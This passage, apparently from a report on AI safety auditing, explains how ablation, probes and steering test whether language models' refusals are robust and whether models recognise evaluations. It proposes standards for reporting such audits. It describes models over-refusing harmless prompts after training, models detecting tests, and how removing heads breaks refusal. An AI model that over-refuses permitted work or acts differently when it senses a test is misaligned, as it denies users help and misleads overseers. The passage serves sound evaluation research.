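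Models may also start to refuse harmless requests. Coalson and Hong tested this with 50 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. The share answered fell by 6 to 26 percentage points in four of the five models and rose by 2 in the fifth. The training data had included other prompts from the same collection, so the effect could be larger on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues found no general increase in such refusals on a different test.

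Protection can also be uneven. For one model that reads images, Xie and colleagues' training only reduced harmful answers to unsafe images from 243 to 231 out of 313 when they damaged its neurons. The trained model gave 182 harmful answers even without damage.

These methods are not specific to refusal, so in principle the same kind of training could make an unwanted behavior harder to remove if the training data rewarded that behavior.

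### Information that a model holds and information that it uses

Auditors often combine ablation with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read specific information from a model's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied it in 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. In one experiment, they asked models whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. When they reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, one Gemma model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, which is below chance.

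A probe trained on the original prompts could still tell test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every kind of rewording. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler kind of probe did less well, reaching at most 0.86 across the models, so how much information appears to be present depends partly on the probe.

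An auditor who looked only at the Gemma model's answers would have concluded that it could not recognize a test, while one who looked only at the probe might have concluded that recognizing tests was shaping its behavior. Across the 37 models, the strength of the probe's signal had almost no correlation (−0.11) with how well the models identified tests in their answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for what models write, since a model that rarely mentions being tested may still represent internally whether it is.

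To test for a causal role, Nayan and colleagues used steering, which pushed the models' activity toward the pattern for tests or the pattern for ordinary use. Steering at one layer had little effect in three models, but steering at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B changed the results on three tasks and moved the share of harmful answers by up to 7.5 percentage points in either direction. Random changes of matching size did not reproduce these effects. These results suggest that intervening at one layer can miss a causal role, just as a single ablation can, although the one-layer and three-layer experiments used different models.

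Ablation tests more directly than steering whether a model relies on a signal when left alone. Steering shows only that strengthening the signal can change behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality*, a 2026 paper, reports ablations of internal features that a probe used. Removing the features that the model also used changed the model's output far more often than removing an equal number that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behavior.

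Auditors can misidentify the cause of even a clear effect on behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that a pattern associated with evaluation awareness may overlap with one that controls refusal. If an intervention changes both, the model may refuse less because it no longer detects the test, or because the intervention acted on refusal directly.

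A probe can help an auditor interpret an ablation that has no effect on behavior. Suppose an auditor removes the components that seem to carry evaluation awareness, and the model's behavior stays the same. If a probe on later layers still detects the information, the ablation did not remove it, and the test gives little evidence about whether the model uses it. If the probe no longer detects it, the behavior probably does not depend on it, unless the model also stores the information in a form that the probe cannot read.

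### A reporting standard

Other people can judge an audit's ablation results only if they know how the auditors produced them. A report should give at least the following:

- The order of removal, including the unit removed, how the auditors ranked the components, and whether they recomputed the ranking after each removal. Random orders and the most damaging order found belong in the same report.
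- The replacement value, with the main result repeated under a second one, because zeroing alone can cause a collapse.
- The measure, with a continuous score beside any pass mark. The grading method matters as well. When Nayan and colleagues searched answers for keywords, 1 of 140 effects of rewording a harmful request was statistically significant. When a language model judged the answers, 21 were.
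- The controls, including random sets of the same size, sets matched by layer and output size, and a check on harmless tasks.
- The joint removals, including the largest size at which the auditors tested every possible set, and the separate losses for comparison.
- The distance to the cliff, with its uncertainty.

Huang and colleagues' results show why the controls should include harmless tasks and checks for readable output. A Qwen model never replied that it was unsure what the user meant when 50 heads were removed, but it did so 46 percent of the time when 200 were removed. A grader would count such replies as harmless, so a damaged model can seem safer when it is only confused. Xie and colleagues checked for this after damaging their trained Qwen model. It still answered every harmless prompt, and its perplexity on harmless text had risen only from 5.65 to 5.68.

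The distance to the cliff needs two figures, one for random damage and one for the most damaging order found. For random damage, auditors can put a limit on the chance of failure even if they never see one. If a safeguard survives n independent random removals of the same size, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its probability of failing is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If none of the randomly chosen removals causes a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is 14 percent after 20 removals, 5 percent after 60, and 1 percent after 300. Likewise, a model that gives no harmful answers to 50 randomly chosen prompts could still have a true harmful-answer rate of almost 6 percent. These limits don't apply to attackers, who would not choose at random.

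For a hypothetical model with 1,024 heads, an audit might report that refusal survived all 60 random removals of 100 heads, so the chance of failure at that level is probably below 5 percent. The auditors also removed heads in the order given by each of three rankings, which they recomputed after every removal. Under the most damaging ranking, refusal held with 13 heads replaced by their means and failed with 14. The score margin in favor of refusing had halved by the eighth removal. Removing any one head by itself never stopped refusal, but the auditors did not test every pair. The smallest set that stops refusal, with mean replacement on these prompts, therefore has between 2 and 14 heads.
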